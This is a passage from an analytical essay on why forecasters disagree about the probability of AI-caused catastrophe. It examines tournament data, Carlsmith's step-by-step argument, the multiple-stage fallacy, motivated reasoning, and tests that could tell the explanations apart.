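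Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for the specific routes, or that the specialists may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen. In the first case, a general sense of danger could have raised the overall estimates without affecting the specific ones. In the second, the estimates would be consistent.

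We might also expect forecasters to agree about the near future if temperament affects people mainly where they have little evidence. Suppose a gloomy forecaster treats any unfamiliar danger as if it had struck in three of the last ten years, and a cheerful one treats it as if it had struck in one. With no other information, they give it a 30% and a 10% chance of striking next year. They then find a century of records in which it struck twice. Adding the records to their initial assumptions, the gloomy forecaster gets (3 + 2) / (10 + 100), or 4.5%, and the cheerful one gets (1 + 2) / (10 + 100), or 2.7%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than two.

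*The Extinction Tournament* reports this kind of pattern in the real forecasts. The history of natural epidemics implies roughly a 20% chance that, by 2100, one will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts put the chance at 8% and the superforecasters at 4%, with both groups allowing for better medicine. The groups also largely agreed about global warming, which scientists have modelled in detail. They disagreed more about global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, none of which has any direct precedent.

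But the same arithmetic applies if the two forecasters' initial assumptions come from careful thought about how fragile civilisation is, because records will outweigh a reasonable belief just as they outweigh a gloomy mood. Agreement about the near future therefore rules out pessimism that affects every answer equally, but it does little to separate temperament from a broad belief about the world. Karger and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that people look for evidence to confirm what they already think when nobody can soon prove them wrong. That would also produce extreme forecasts only at long range.

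### Neuroticism and openness

A commenter called ramekin on the Effective Altruism Forum made the most detailed case for personality as an explanation. Neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and see threats, and openness to new experiences and ideas are two of the five broad traits psychologists often use to describe personality. ramekin suggests that neurotic people start by assuming the world is dangerous, while open people are more willing to entertain strange and disturbing arguments, such as the argument that AI will end civilisation.

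The theory has to explain why people who agree about 2030 can still disagree about 2100. ramekin argues that a question about the end of the century is so abstract that people have little to go on except their sense of whether bizarre and horrible things are common. A question about a benchmark score in 2030 is more concrete. Since personality changes slowly, the theory would also explain why months of argument in the tournament, and eight weeks in the later adversarial collaboration, changed so few people's minds.

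Neuroticism fits the correlation across dangers quite well, since there is no obvious reason why an anxious person should fear AI and not nuclear weapons. Openness fits it less well, because nuclear war is a familiar idea that people can take seriously without an unusual tolerance for strange arguments. If openness were the main difference between the groups, we'd expect them to be much further apart on AI than on nuclear war, but the ratios for extinction are eight for AI and seven for nuclear war. The comparison isn't exact, because the nuclear specialists and the AI specialists were different people.

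ramekin also thinks that openness influenced who took part. Superforecasters are used to tournaments, but for most experts it was an odd way to spend several months, and 51% of them dropped out compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. One participant gave duller reasons for staying, namely that they had made a commitment, wanted to see more forecasting, and would get paid.

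ramekin suggested giving the participants a personality test but had no scores to show that the two groups differed. Even a difference in neuroticism would need careful interpretation, because years of thinking about human extinction could make a person anxious. It would be more convincing if scores taken before people had studied the subject predicted their estimates afterwards.

### Pessimism among economists and consumers

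Researchers in other fields have also found people whose answers lean the same way across subjects or over time. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg proposed that how dangerous a person thinks a particular hazard is depends partly on "general risk sensitivity", a tendency to rate all sorts of hazards as large or small. Like the tournament's correlation, this describes a pattern in people's answers but doesn't explain its cause. Someone could rate many hazards as large because of anxiety or because of how they use a rating scale.

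In *Why Do Forecasters Disagree?* (2010), Patton and Timmermann studied professional forecasts of American growth and inflation. The forecasters' differences persisted over time and were larger for distant periods than for near ones. Differences in information couldn't explain this, so Patton and Timmermann attributed it to different prior beliefs or models of the economy. A forecaster who is optimistic about growth year after year may have a cheerful temperament, but may equally have a model with a high long-run growth rate. The tournament's participants faced far stranger questions, but they also agreed more about the near future, so part of their disagreement may be the ordinary result of looking further ahead.

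Rupal Kamdar's *The Inattentive Consumer* has stronger evidence of a general mood, because the consumers it studies hold an odd combination of beliefs. She found that a single factor, which she calls sentiment, drives much of the variation in American consumers' expectations. Optimistic consumers expect a stronger economy and lower inflation, although in recent decades inflation has tended to rise when the economy is strong. They seem to group good things together even when those things don't usually occur together. The tournament's correlation between AI, disease and nuclear war is not odd in this way, because a fragile world would be more exposed to all three.

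Professional forecasters have much more practice than consumers, and superforecasters are probably less prone to this kind of mistake. But consumers can compare their expectations with prices and wages every month, while nobody can check forecasts of human extinction that way.

### Were the pessimists worse forecasters?

By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

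The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had predicted in the 2024 interview that the results would be muddled, because people who disagreed about the distant future had made similar forecasts about the near future.

The result is evidence against one form of pessimism, the habit of exaggerating the chance of unlikely events. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so if the people with high estimates of extinction had that habit, they should have scored worse than the others, and they didn't. But accuracy is an indirect measure of pessimism, because a pessimist can gain accuracy on questions where the news turns out to be bad, even if they lose it on others. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that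 nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. On questions where such rules do well, differences in temperament or insight are hard to detect.

The tournament also measured accuracy by asking participants to predict each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from all sources. The organisers were testing whether this skill might be an early sign of good long-run forecasting. But people often assume that others think as they do, and more than half of the participants were superforecasters, whose estimates were mostly low. Anyone with low estimates who made that assumption would have predicted the others' forecasts well. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, as we'd expect if they were making the same assumption.

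The errors are more informative than the overall scores. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%, to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups were also too optimistic about clean technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

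The experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters about clean technology, which a generally pessimistic group would not have been. They seem instead to expect technology to change the world quickly, for better or worse. The AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. Expecting rapid technological change would raise estimates of the danger from AI and engineered disease but not from asteroids, which is roughly the pattern in the medians. It explains the gap over nuclear war less well, since nuclear weapons have existed since 1945.

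These comparisons are between groups, and specialists may simply be enthusiastic about their own subject. Karger's impression was that the experts who expected spending on AI training to rise fastest didn't differ much from the other experts in their estimates of risk. If a belief in rapid technological change does connect one person's estimates for different dangers, a forecast of next year's spending won't reveal it.

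## Do forecasters adjust the steps to fit a conclusion they already hold?

A forecaster who is already convinced that the total risk is about 10% may also work backward, perhaps without noticing, and choose step estimates that multiply to roughly that figure. The changes needed are small, and each new estimate would seem reasonable on its own. For example, Carlsmith's estimates multiply to about 5%. To double that, a forecaster could raise Timelines and High-Impact Failures from 65% to 74%, Incentives from 80% to 91%, and Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment from 40% to 46%.

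If forecasters adjust the steps to fit a conclusion they already hold, the worried ones should give more consistent estimates across the steps than the others, because a high total requires a high estimate for every step. But the same pattern would appear if everyone estimated the steps honestly and then multiplied the estimates.

### Reasoning with and without a motive

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be reasonable. They search their memory for facts that support the conclusion and accept it only if they can build a case that might persuade a neutral observer. In one experiment she describes, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but men showed no such difference.

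On Kunda's account, then, a forecaster can't believe just any number. But the limit is loose here, because there are no records of how often AI systems disempower humanity, and a clever person can argue respectably for 20% or for 80%.

People can also adjust their judgments to fit a conclusion they have no wish to reach. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked people to judge a libel case in which a company sued an investor for posting a damaging message on an electronic bulletin board. Before they saw the case, participants gave their opinions on the disputed points in other settings, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. A person's opinion on one point then did little to predict their opinion on the others. After they had read both sides' arguments and reached a verdict, participants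 mostly agreed on every point with the side they had found for.

Participants' opinions had started to shift before they gave a final verdict, so they weren't only justifying a decision they had already announced. In another version, Holyoak and Simon changed what participants learned about the investor's character. This affected which side participants favoured and what they thought a bulletin board resembled, though the investor's character has no bearing on the second question.

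Simon, Snow and Read (2004) found similar shifts in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, using the case of an employee accused of theft. Changing one piece of evidence altered how convincing people found other, unrelated pieces. The shifts also occurred when people were only memorising the evidence and did not have to give a verdict.

None of these participants had anything to gain from the outcome, so step estimates that fit a forecaster's total don't show that the forecaster wanted the total to be high or low. The experiments are also closer to the AI case than the classic halo studies are, because participants weighed separate points in one argument.

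In the libel case, however, a person leaning towards the company had reason to favour it on every point, whereas someone leaning towards a low risk of catastrophe can accept that several steps are likely and still conclude that the risk is low. The superforecasters did roughly that in their final round. A shift towards "AI is not that dangerous" could explain why their medians fell for the last three steps, but not why they rose for the first three.

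The evidence that wanting an outcome makes it seem more likely is mixed. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews the experiments. In many of them, people guessed whether the next card from a pack would be marked, knowing that a marked card would win or lose them something. They predicted a marked card more often when it would win them something. But when experimenters asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, the effect was weak or absent. Forecasters of AI risk give probabilities, so the weaker result is the relevant one.

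Critics usually suspect that forecasters want to hold a certain opinion because of their jobs or friends, whatever they hope will happen. Simple wishful thinking would lower everyone's estimates, since almost nobody wants humanity to lose control of AI. Like a shared mood, it would create no correlation between the estimates unless some people were more prone to it than others.

### Kokotajlo's two totals

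If forecasters fit the steps to a conclusion, the product of their step estimates should match their overall probability. The six estimates Kokotajlo gave as a reviewer multiply to about 44%, but he put his overall probability at 65%. Of the eleven people with complete estimates for the first five steps, he is the only one whose two figures clearly differ. For the other ten, the overall figure is within a percentage point of the product.

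There are at least two innocent explanations. The first is that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith allowed for this when he called the product of his own estimates a lower bound. Lifland, for example, gave 30% for Carlsmith's argument but 35 to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

This can't easily account for all of Kokotajlo's extra 21 points. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* records Carlsmith's view that nearly any story of this kind of catastrophe includes the last three steps, and that the systems have to exist first. If so, the extra points have to come from cases in which the systems are feasible but incentives are weak or alignment is comparatively easy. By Kokotajlo's estimates, such cases have a probability of 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.75), or 25%. To reach a total of 65%, he would have to think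 that catastrophe follows in about 86% of them, slightly more than the 84% his estimates imply when incentives are strong and alignment is hard. It would be odd to think that easier alignment makes catastrophe more likely, so unless his 65% covers other kinds of catastrophe, some of the gap must have another source.

Commenting on Carlsmith's collection of reviews, Kokotajlo gave the distribution that his six numbers imply and added that his real view was somewhat more pessimistic, for reasons to do with the "multiple-stage fallacy". He distrusts the multiplication, or at least the numbers that people use in it. To get 65% from the steps alone, he would have to cut his chance of each step failing by almost half, which would raise Timelines from 77% to 87% and Alignment Difficulty from 75% to 86%.

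So Kokotajlo has an opinion about the total that doesn't come from his step estimates. But he published steps that contradict it, whereas someone adjusting the steps to fit would make them agree. The ten people whose figures agree are harder to interpret. They may have estimated the steps and multiplied, or tried several sets of numbers until the product looked right, and both methods would produce the same table.

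Ben Garfinkel seems unlikely to have chosen his estimates for the steps to match a total he already believed. They multiply to 0.4%, which he said surprised him a little because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of per cent. He let the 0.4% stand, though he thought the long list of premises might have pushed it down.

Soares came closer to working backwards. He openly used the total to correct the steps when he blamed his later estimates for the low total of his six-step version. Whether this was a mistake depends on why he thought the total was too low. If he had evidence about the whole outcome, such as the fate of less intelligent species, a calculated total that contradicts it is a reason to recheck the steps, but if he had only a strong feeling, rechecking them would make that feeling look like the result of an analysis.

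### The multiple-stage fallacy

The phrase Kokotajlo used refers to how a long list of premises can produce a low probability for almost anything. The standard example is *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), in which the election analyst Nate Silver divided Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and so about a 2% chance of the nomination, which Trump won the following year.

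Soares thinks Carlsmith's report has the same flaw. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will tend to give each step a probability not far from 50%, so the answer depends mainly on the number of steps. At 50% each, six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith presented his argument in both six steps and three, and Soares found it striking that Carlsmith's 5% was so close to 4.4%, the geometric mean of those two figures.

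The effect is smaller when people are willing to give high probabilities, but it doesn't disappear.

| Probability given to every step | Total after 3 steps | After 6 steps | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

The possible errors are in the inputs rather than the multiplication. People may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one, they may avoid numbers like 98% out of modesty, and the list of steps may leave out other routes to the same result.

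In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2022), Lifland also objected to the direction of the argument. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and Lifland suspects that this framing leads both author and reviewers towards low estimates. He would rather ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares makes a similar point with an example in which moderate estimates for each step produce a high chance of disaster. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes it seriously. Somebody trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of disaster.

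Carlsmith had a good reply to this. He said survival doesn't require all three, because alignment might turn out to be easy enough to solve in ten years, or a mediocre research community might manage an easy version of the problem. More generally, he thinks arguments differ in how many separate claims they need. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply several small probabilities. Someone who argues that one cause drives everything should name that cause and give it a probability. He thinks the AI argument needs at least two separate claims (that the systems arrive and that people fail to control them) and probably three.

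Analysts can also make the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that listing alternative routes to an event can make it seem too likely. If an analyst names six routes to catastrophe, gives each a 20% chance, and treats them as independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. Some of those routes may be the same one described differently, which would make 74% too high. One commenter on Carlsmith's report, drawing on experience with geopolitical questions, defended breaking events into steps on the grounds that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

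Carlsmith's own figures don't quite fit Soares's explanation. If the number of steps were driving his answer, the three-step version should have given a much higher probability than the six-step one, but both gave about 5%. The agreement was partly deliberate, because Carlsmith was trying to keep the versions consistent, and he must have adjusted some of the estimates in light of others. That is reasonable, since probabilities that describe the same event ought to agree.

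In an extra question, Good Judgment asked its 21 superforecasters whether the product of their step estimates differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and if so in which direction. Of the 20 who gave a number for every step, 13 gave an overall probability that matches the product of their steps, allowing for rounding. Another wrote "less than 1%", which is compatible with a product of about 0.01%.

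The other six are more interesting.

| Superforecaster | Product of the six steps | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 10 | 0.0002% | "20% or around 0%" |

Four of these totals are above the product and one is below it. Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's totals were also above their products, which slightly supports the idea that long chains come out lower than people's overall judgment. But expert 4 seems to have ignored the conditions in the later steps, as we saw earlier, and expert 10's figures are averages of two forecasts, so they may not multiply correctly. The 13 whose totals match may have reached the same figure by direct judgment, or they may have just multiplied their steps.

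The group medians aren't evidence about how any individual reasoned, because the median of many people's products doesn't have to equal the product of their medians. In May 2023, the superforecasters' median estimates for the steps multiplied to 0.2%, while their median for the whole chain was 1%, a gap that could be mistaken for distrust of multiplying. In the first round, the gap ran the other way, with the medians multiplying to 0.9% and an overall median of 0.3%.

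### The motives people allege

People on both sides of the debate over AI risk say their opponents have motives for believing what they do. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that professional experts on AI risk are "paid to be doomers". Soares suspects the people building AI, and predicts that their research would continue even after a serious accident because of business interests and "the psychological forces pushing researchers to believe in their research".

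Others allege that concern for one's reputation has pushed estimates down. A commenter on Carlsmith's report, whose own estimates are much higher than Carlsmith's, said that members of the effective altruism movement start with a probability of something like 25% or 70%, worry that they will sound like cranks, and find a way to justify a figure between 1% and 10%, which sounds moderate but still makes the problem worth working on. The commenter didn't know whether this applied to Carlsmith and admitted that it was rude to open a discussion by psychologising. Another participant added that low estimates protect an organisation's credibility, but that people who are severely concerned about AI are more likely to choose to work on AI safety.

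None of these stories comes with evidence that the motive changed anyone's estimate, though they are plausible and some are probably true of somebody. People whose salaries depend on AI being dangerous may have taken the job because they already thought it was. In that case the belief explains the motive, and the salary might have had no effect on their estimates. Comparing safety researchers with other people can't separate these possibilities. That would take estimates from the same people before and after they acquired the motive, or something that gave the motive to some people at random.

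One person can also have conflicting motives. Kokotajlo gave his 65% before he joined OpenAI in 2022. An employee there had a financial reason to think the company's work was safe and, if he had worried friends, a social reason to think the opposite. Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't* (2024) that he left after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and gave up what would probably have been a large sum of money rather than sign an agreement not to criticise it. That is fairly good evidence that he wasn't following his financial interest, but it doesn't show whether friends, reputation or a wish to be consistent with his earlier views influenced him. Someone determined to find a motive for a forecast can nearly always find one that fits, so finding one is weak evidence that it shaped the forecast.

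If someone who profits from AI says that it is safe, it still makes sense to check their arguments more closely than a disinterested person's. But their financial interest doesn't change the probability that AI systems will resist correction.

### Is it suspicious to be pessimistic about every step?

Perhaps we can treat the pattern of opinions as a warning without identifying a motive. Hrishikesh Joshi (2020) argues this way about politics in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*. In the United States, a person's opinion on gun control is a good guide to their opinions on abortion, taxes and climate change, even though these questions have almost no bearing on one another. If one party is right about all of them, its supporters have been reliably right about unrelated questions, while the other party's supporters have been reliably wrong, which is worse than guessing. Joshi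 sees no good explanation for such a difference in reliability. More likely, people have taken a package of opinions from their party, so they should be less confident in it.

Applied to AI, the argument would be that people who are pessimistic about timelines, alignment, institutions and everything else have probably adopted a package of views too. That assumes the steps are as unrelated as guns and taxes, and many of them aren't. The strongest correlation among Carlsmith's reviewers was between Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, and a low opinion of society's competence is a reason to worry about both. Someone who rates both likely or both unlikely may simply have considered what they have in common.

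A better test would use two steps with little in common, such as Incentives and Catastrophe. The first is about what companies and governments will find useful, and the second is largely about ethics. The correlation between them was slightly negative among both the reviewers and the superforecasters, so there is no sign that either group treated them as a package. Timelines and Catastrophe are also fairly unrelated. The reviewers' correlation of 0.59 would fit Joshi's argument, but it could be due to chance, and the superforecasters' was slightly negative. The argument therefore has little support, since the clearest clustering is between steps with an obvious connection and the evidence of clustering elsewhere is thin or contradictory.

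Joshi's argument might apply better to the other opinions that often go with high estimates. Particular views about the moral status of animals, the value of future generations and the usefulness of prediction markets are common in the same social circles as worry about AI, but they have little bearing on whether a misaligned system could defeat humanity. Someone who holds all of these views has some reason to ask how many they reached independently. So does someone who combines optimism about AI with the usual opinions of technology investors.

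Gregory Lewis, in *Beware Surprising and Suspicious Convergence* (2016), describes a related warning sign. He imagines a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, he replies that giving to the opera is the best way to improve that too. Opera might do some good for both, but the best option by one standard is rarely the best by a very different one, so the most likely explanation is that he started with the opera and looked for reasons.

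The estimates for AI steps don't fit this pattern very well, because nobody is choosing the best of many options. The warning seems more useful for what people conclude from their estimates. We should be wary if a researcher decides that the most likely catastrophe is also the one their own field can prevent, using policies they supported before they had heard of AI. We should be just as wary if an investor concludes that the technology they have funded is extremely profitable, unusually safe, and best left unregulated.

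Selection can also make a group look as if its members adopted their beliefs as a package. Suppose people judge six unrelated steps independently, and half are pessimistic about each one. Only one person in 64 will be pessimistic about all six, but those people will have the highest overall estimates of catastrophe, and so the most reason to make AI safety their career. Nearly everyone in the field could then be pessimistic about every step, even though no one copied anyone else or was swayed by a motive.

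This kind of selection can still bias estimates. If people differ partly because of random error, those who enter the field will tend to be the ones who erred upwards, often on several steps at once, and their estimates will tend to be too high. But if some people are better at noticing danger early, the field may have attracted them first, and their estimates would then be more accurate than other people's.

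### When different starting beliefs look like bias

It is reasonable to be more suspicious of a result that conflicts with what you already have grounds to believe. Yet critics often infer a motive when a pessimist accepts an alarming study at once and finds faults in a reassuring one, or when an optimist does the reverse. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, point out that people with different political loyalties usually have different prior beliefs as well. Many experiments that seem to show the effect of loyalty could therefore be showing the effect of those beliefs.

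Clara and Dan, who give 80% and 20% to alignment being very hard, can illustrate this. Suppose a new study concludes that it is very hard. Both of them think there is a 50% chance that the study is sound, in which case its conclusion is right, and a 50% chance that it is worthless, in which case its conclusion is no better than a coin toss. For someone whose credence is p, the probability that the study is sound, once they have seen the conclusion, is

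0.5p / (0.5p + 0.25) = p / (p + 0.5).

Clara now gives the study a 62% chance of being sound, and Dan gives it 29%. If the study had reached the opposite conclusion, their figures would have been swapped. Each trusts the study more when its conclusion matches what they already believed, even though neither cares what the answer is and both have applied the rules of probability correctly.

Their other beliefs change in the same direction. Clara's credence that alignment is very hard rises from 80% to 92%, and Dan's rises from 20% to 43%. If the study had made Dan more confident that alignment is easy, this model couldn't explain it. Even that would not prove motivated reasoning, because a richer model might explain it, for instance if Dan thought the researchers always exaggerate.

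Michael Thaler avoided the problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked Americans factual questions on politically charged subjects, such as how crime had changed under a particular president. For each question, participants gave their median guess, meaning they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below it. They then received a message saying the truth was above or below their guess. The message was equally likely to come from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants estimated how likely the source was to be truthful.

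The design works because people think the truth is equally likely to be above or below their median, so they expect both the truthful source and the lying source to say "above" half the time. The message therefore gives them no evidence about which source sent it, and they should answer 50% whatever they believed beforehand. Clara and Dan would both do this, but Thaler's participants trusted messages more when the content favoured their party's view of the world. Differences in their prior beliefs can't explain that.

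He used the same method in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), on topics such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where nearly everyone hopes for the same answer. People didn't trust the good news more than the bad. This finding and the weak results for probabilities in Krizan and Windschitl's review suggest that group loyalty is a more likely source of bias about AI than hope or fear about the future.

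This method requires the experimenter to know the right answer, so nobody can use it on the probability that AI will disempower humanity. It would work for facts that are more welcome to one side than the other, such as how often a current model deceives its testers in a given experiment. A forecaster who failed such a test would show bias in judging evidence about AI, but not necessarily in their step estimates, which they may have settled years earlier for other reasons.

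## Which tests could tell the explanations apart?

Researchers can't use Thaler's method on the step estimates themselves, but they can learn a good deal by changing something about the questions or the forecasters and seeing which estimates change. The table shows what each explanation predicts for seven tests. A "gap" is the difference between the worried forecasters' answers and everyone else's.

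| Test | Shared driver | Halo effect | Dispositional pessimism | Motivated reasoning or coherence shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have everyone assume the same thing about the driver | The gap closes | The gap remains | The gap remains | The gap remains |
| 2. Ask about other risks and good outcomes | Answers lean only where the driver matters | More harm and less benefit from AI, no difference elsewhere | More harm and less benefit on every subject | Answers lean only where they support the conclusion |
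| 3. Ask about pairs that should move in opposite directions | Negative correlation | Weaker negative correlation, or a positive one | Weaker negative correlation, or a positive one | Whichever sign supports the conclusion |
| 4. Separate the steps and hide the conclusion | The correlation stays | It weakens if the questions no longer call up the impression | The correlation stays | The correlation weakens |
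| 5. Give evidence about one step | Connected steps move by a predictable amount | Every step moves the same way | Connected steps move, from a gloomier start | Other steps move to protect the total, or to fit a new one |
| 6. Change mood or incentives at random | Little effect | Mood moves every step | Little effect, since the disposition is stable | Incentives move the steps |
| 7. Score questions once the answers are known | Errors cluster on questions that share the driver | Errors lean towards bad news about AI | Errors lean towards bad news on every subject | Errors favour the conclusion |

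Forecasters who tend to give high numbers could also produce several of these results, so every test needs some questions where a high number means a good outcome is likely.

### Make everyone assume the same thing

Clara and Dan, from the two-step model, disagree only about H, the claim that alignment is very hard. If a researcher asks them both for P(B | A and H), the probability of B supposing that A has happened and H is true, both should answer 80%. If their answers differ, they disagree about something besides how likely H is.

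The size of the gap between forecasters depends on whether the researcher asks them to assume that H is true or that it is false. Suppose that Clara's estimates are high only because she is gloomy, and that her gloom again multiplies every chance of a good outcome by 8/17. If both forecasters assume that H is true, Dan gives B 80% and Clara gives it 91%. If they assume that H is false, he gives it 20% and she gives it 62%. When other people already think a bad outcome is likely, a gloomy forecaster's estimate can't be much higher than theirs, so the question about easy alignment reveals much more. Researchers who asked only about hard alignment might mistake the 11-point gap for agreement.

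The two answers also allow a consistency check. Once A has happened, Dan thinks H is 50% likely, so his ordinary estimate for B should be 50%, halfway between 80% and 20%. If he says 70% instead, something other than H is affecting his answer.

But a gap can remain even if mood has no effect, because forecasters may disagree about what H does to B. Economists have met the same problem. In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2022) examined why people's forecasts of unemployment and inflation differ so much. People might know different things about the current state of the economy, or have different ideas about how it works.

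One study surveyed about 6,500 American households and 1,500 experts. In the main survey, respondents were told the current unemployment and inflation rates and forecast both for the next year, assuming that nothing unusual happened. They then forecast both again after a hypothetical shock, such as a $30 rise in the price of oil or a half-point rise in the central bank's interest rate. Subtracting the first forecast from the second gave each person's belief about the effect of the shock and removed any general difference in how people saw the economy.

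Andre and colleagues also told respondents what caused each shock. They said that the oil price rose because of production problems in the Middle East, and that the central bank raised its rate without changing its view of the economy. Without that last detail, a respondent might have taken the higher rate as a sign that the bank expected inflation, and so predicted more inflation.

People still disagreed, even about the direction of the effects. Among the experts, 72% thought the higher interest rate would raise unemployment and 15% thought it would lower it, compared with 51% and 33% of households. Most households expected the higher rate to increase inflation, while most experts expected it to reduce inflation. People seem to disagree partly because some think of companies passing on their borrowing costs to customers, while others think of customers spending less. When the researchers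 drew randomly chosen households' attention to spending, those households forecast lower inflation.

An AI version might ask forecasters to imagine that a mathematical discovery makes alignment easy without affecting how fast AI improves or how careful companies are, and to estimate Disempowerment with and without the discovery. If the gap remained, the researcher would need to know how each forecaster thought the discovery mattered. Andre and colleagues put an open text box on the same page as the forecasts, so that people described their reasoning as they forecast, and showed them a list of possible mechanisms only afterwards. Even so, their attention experiment suggests that people may form some of these models on the spot, so asking about H could create the belief the researcher meant to measure.

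Subtraction can also mislead, because it removes a general leaning only if the leaning adds the same number of points to both answers. Dan's two answers for B are 60 points apart, but gloomy Clara's are only 28 points apart, as if she thought alignment mattered less. Yet for both of them, hard alignment cuts the chance of a good outcome to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Nobody knows in advance which scale suits a particular person's gloom, so it would be wise to report both differences and ratios.

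### Ask about other dangers, and about good news

Control questions should cover harms and benefits, both from AI and from unrelated things, such as volcanoes or a treaty to protect fisheries. Someone with a bad impression of AI should expect more disasters and fewer cures from AI, while someone who thinks AI will soon be extremely powerful may expect more of both.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has covered both harms and benefits of AI. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the ninth wave covered global catastrophes, rising authoritarianism and cybercrime, and the tenth covered health, longevity, wealth and happiness. Experts forecast that rapid progress could bring an extra ten years of life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that people cannot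 currently eradicate. An analyst with the individual answers could check whether the people who expected the most harm expected less benefit, as they would under a halo effect, or more.

If forecasters who give higher estimates for the steps to catastrophe also give higher estimates for good outcomes from AI, that would count against a general bad impression of AI as the explanation. They could believe that AI will be powerful, or they could have a habit of giving high numbers. Asking them about good outcomes unrelated to AI can separate these two explanations, because only the habit would raise those estimates.

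The choice of other dangers is harder, since a low opinion of institutions could also make people's estimates for AI and engineered disease correlate. Ideally, the test would include several unfamiliar dangers that depend on institutions to very different degrees. If estimates for all of them correlated equally strongly with those for AI, temperament would be the more likely explanation. Passing moods can also affect estimates of unrelated risks, as the experiments with newspaper stories showed, so the same people should answer again some months later.

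### Look for pairs that should move apart

General gloom is easiest to detect where, under a sensible causal model, one bad outcome makes another less likely. For example, *Attention-Driven Sentiment and the Business Cycle* (Kamdar and Ray, 2024), a later version of Kamdar's work on sentiment, found that consumers who expected unemployment to rise forecast inflation about two percentage points higher, on average, than those who expected unemployment to fall. Professional forecasters who predicted high unemployment instead tended to predict lower inflation.

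In a 2019 version of their paper, Andre and colleagues tested directly whether people expect bad things to go together. They asked household respondents whether higher inflation, unemployment, taxes and so on were good or bad, then worked out what each person would predict by assuming that bad leads to bad and good leads to good. Respondents were 21 percentage points more likely to predict the direction supported by standard economic models and evidence when this rule also gave that direction. The effect was about the same size when the researchers compared only answers from the same person. However, people rated the variables after making their predictions, so some may have called inflation bad because they already believed it caused unemployment.

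For AI, a suitable pair of events might be a serious but recoverable accident by 2035 and a permanent loss of control by 2070. If forecasters think accidents lead people to take more precautions, and differ mainly about how often weak systems misbehave, their estimates for the two events should be negatively correlated, but this need not hold for forecasters who think society learns nothing. The researcher should ask each forecaster, preferably on another day, whether an accident would make the later disaster more or less likely, and analyse the two groups separately.

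A correlation of zero would be easy to misread, because a halo can cancel out a negative correlation between forecasters' considered opinions and make the steps look unrelated. If those opinions correlate at −0.3 and the halo adds variance equal to 30% of theirs, the formula for halo gives (−0.3 + 0.3) / 1.3, which is zero.

### Separate the steps

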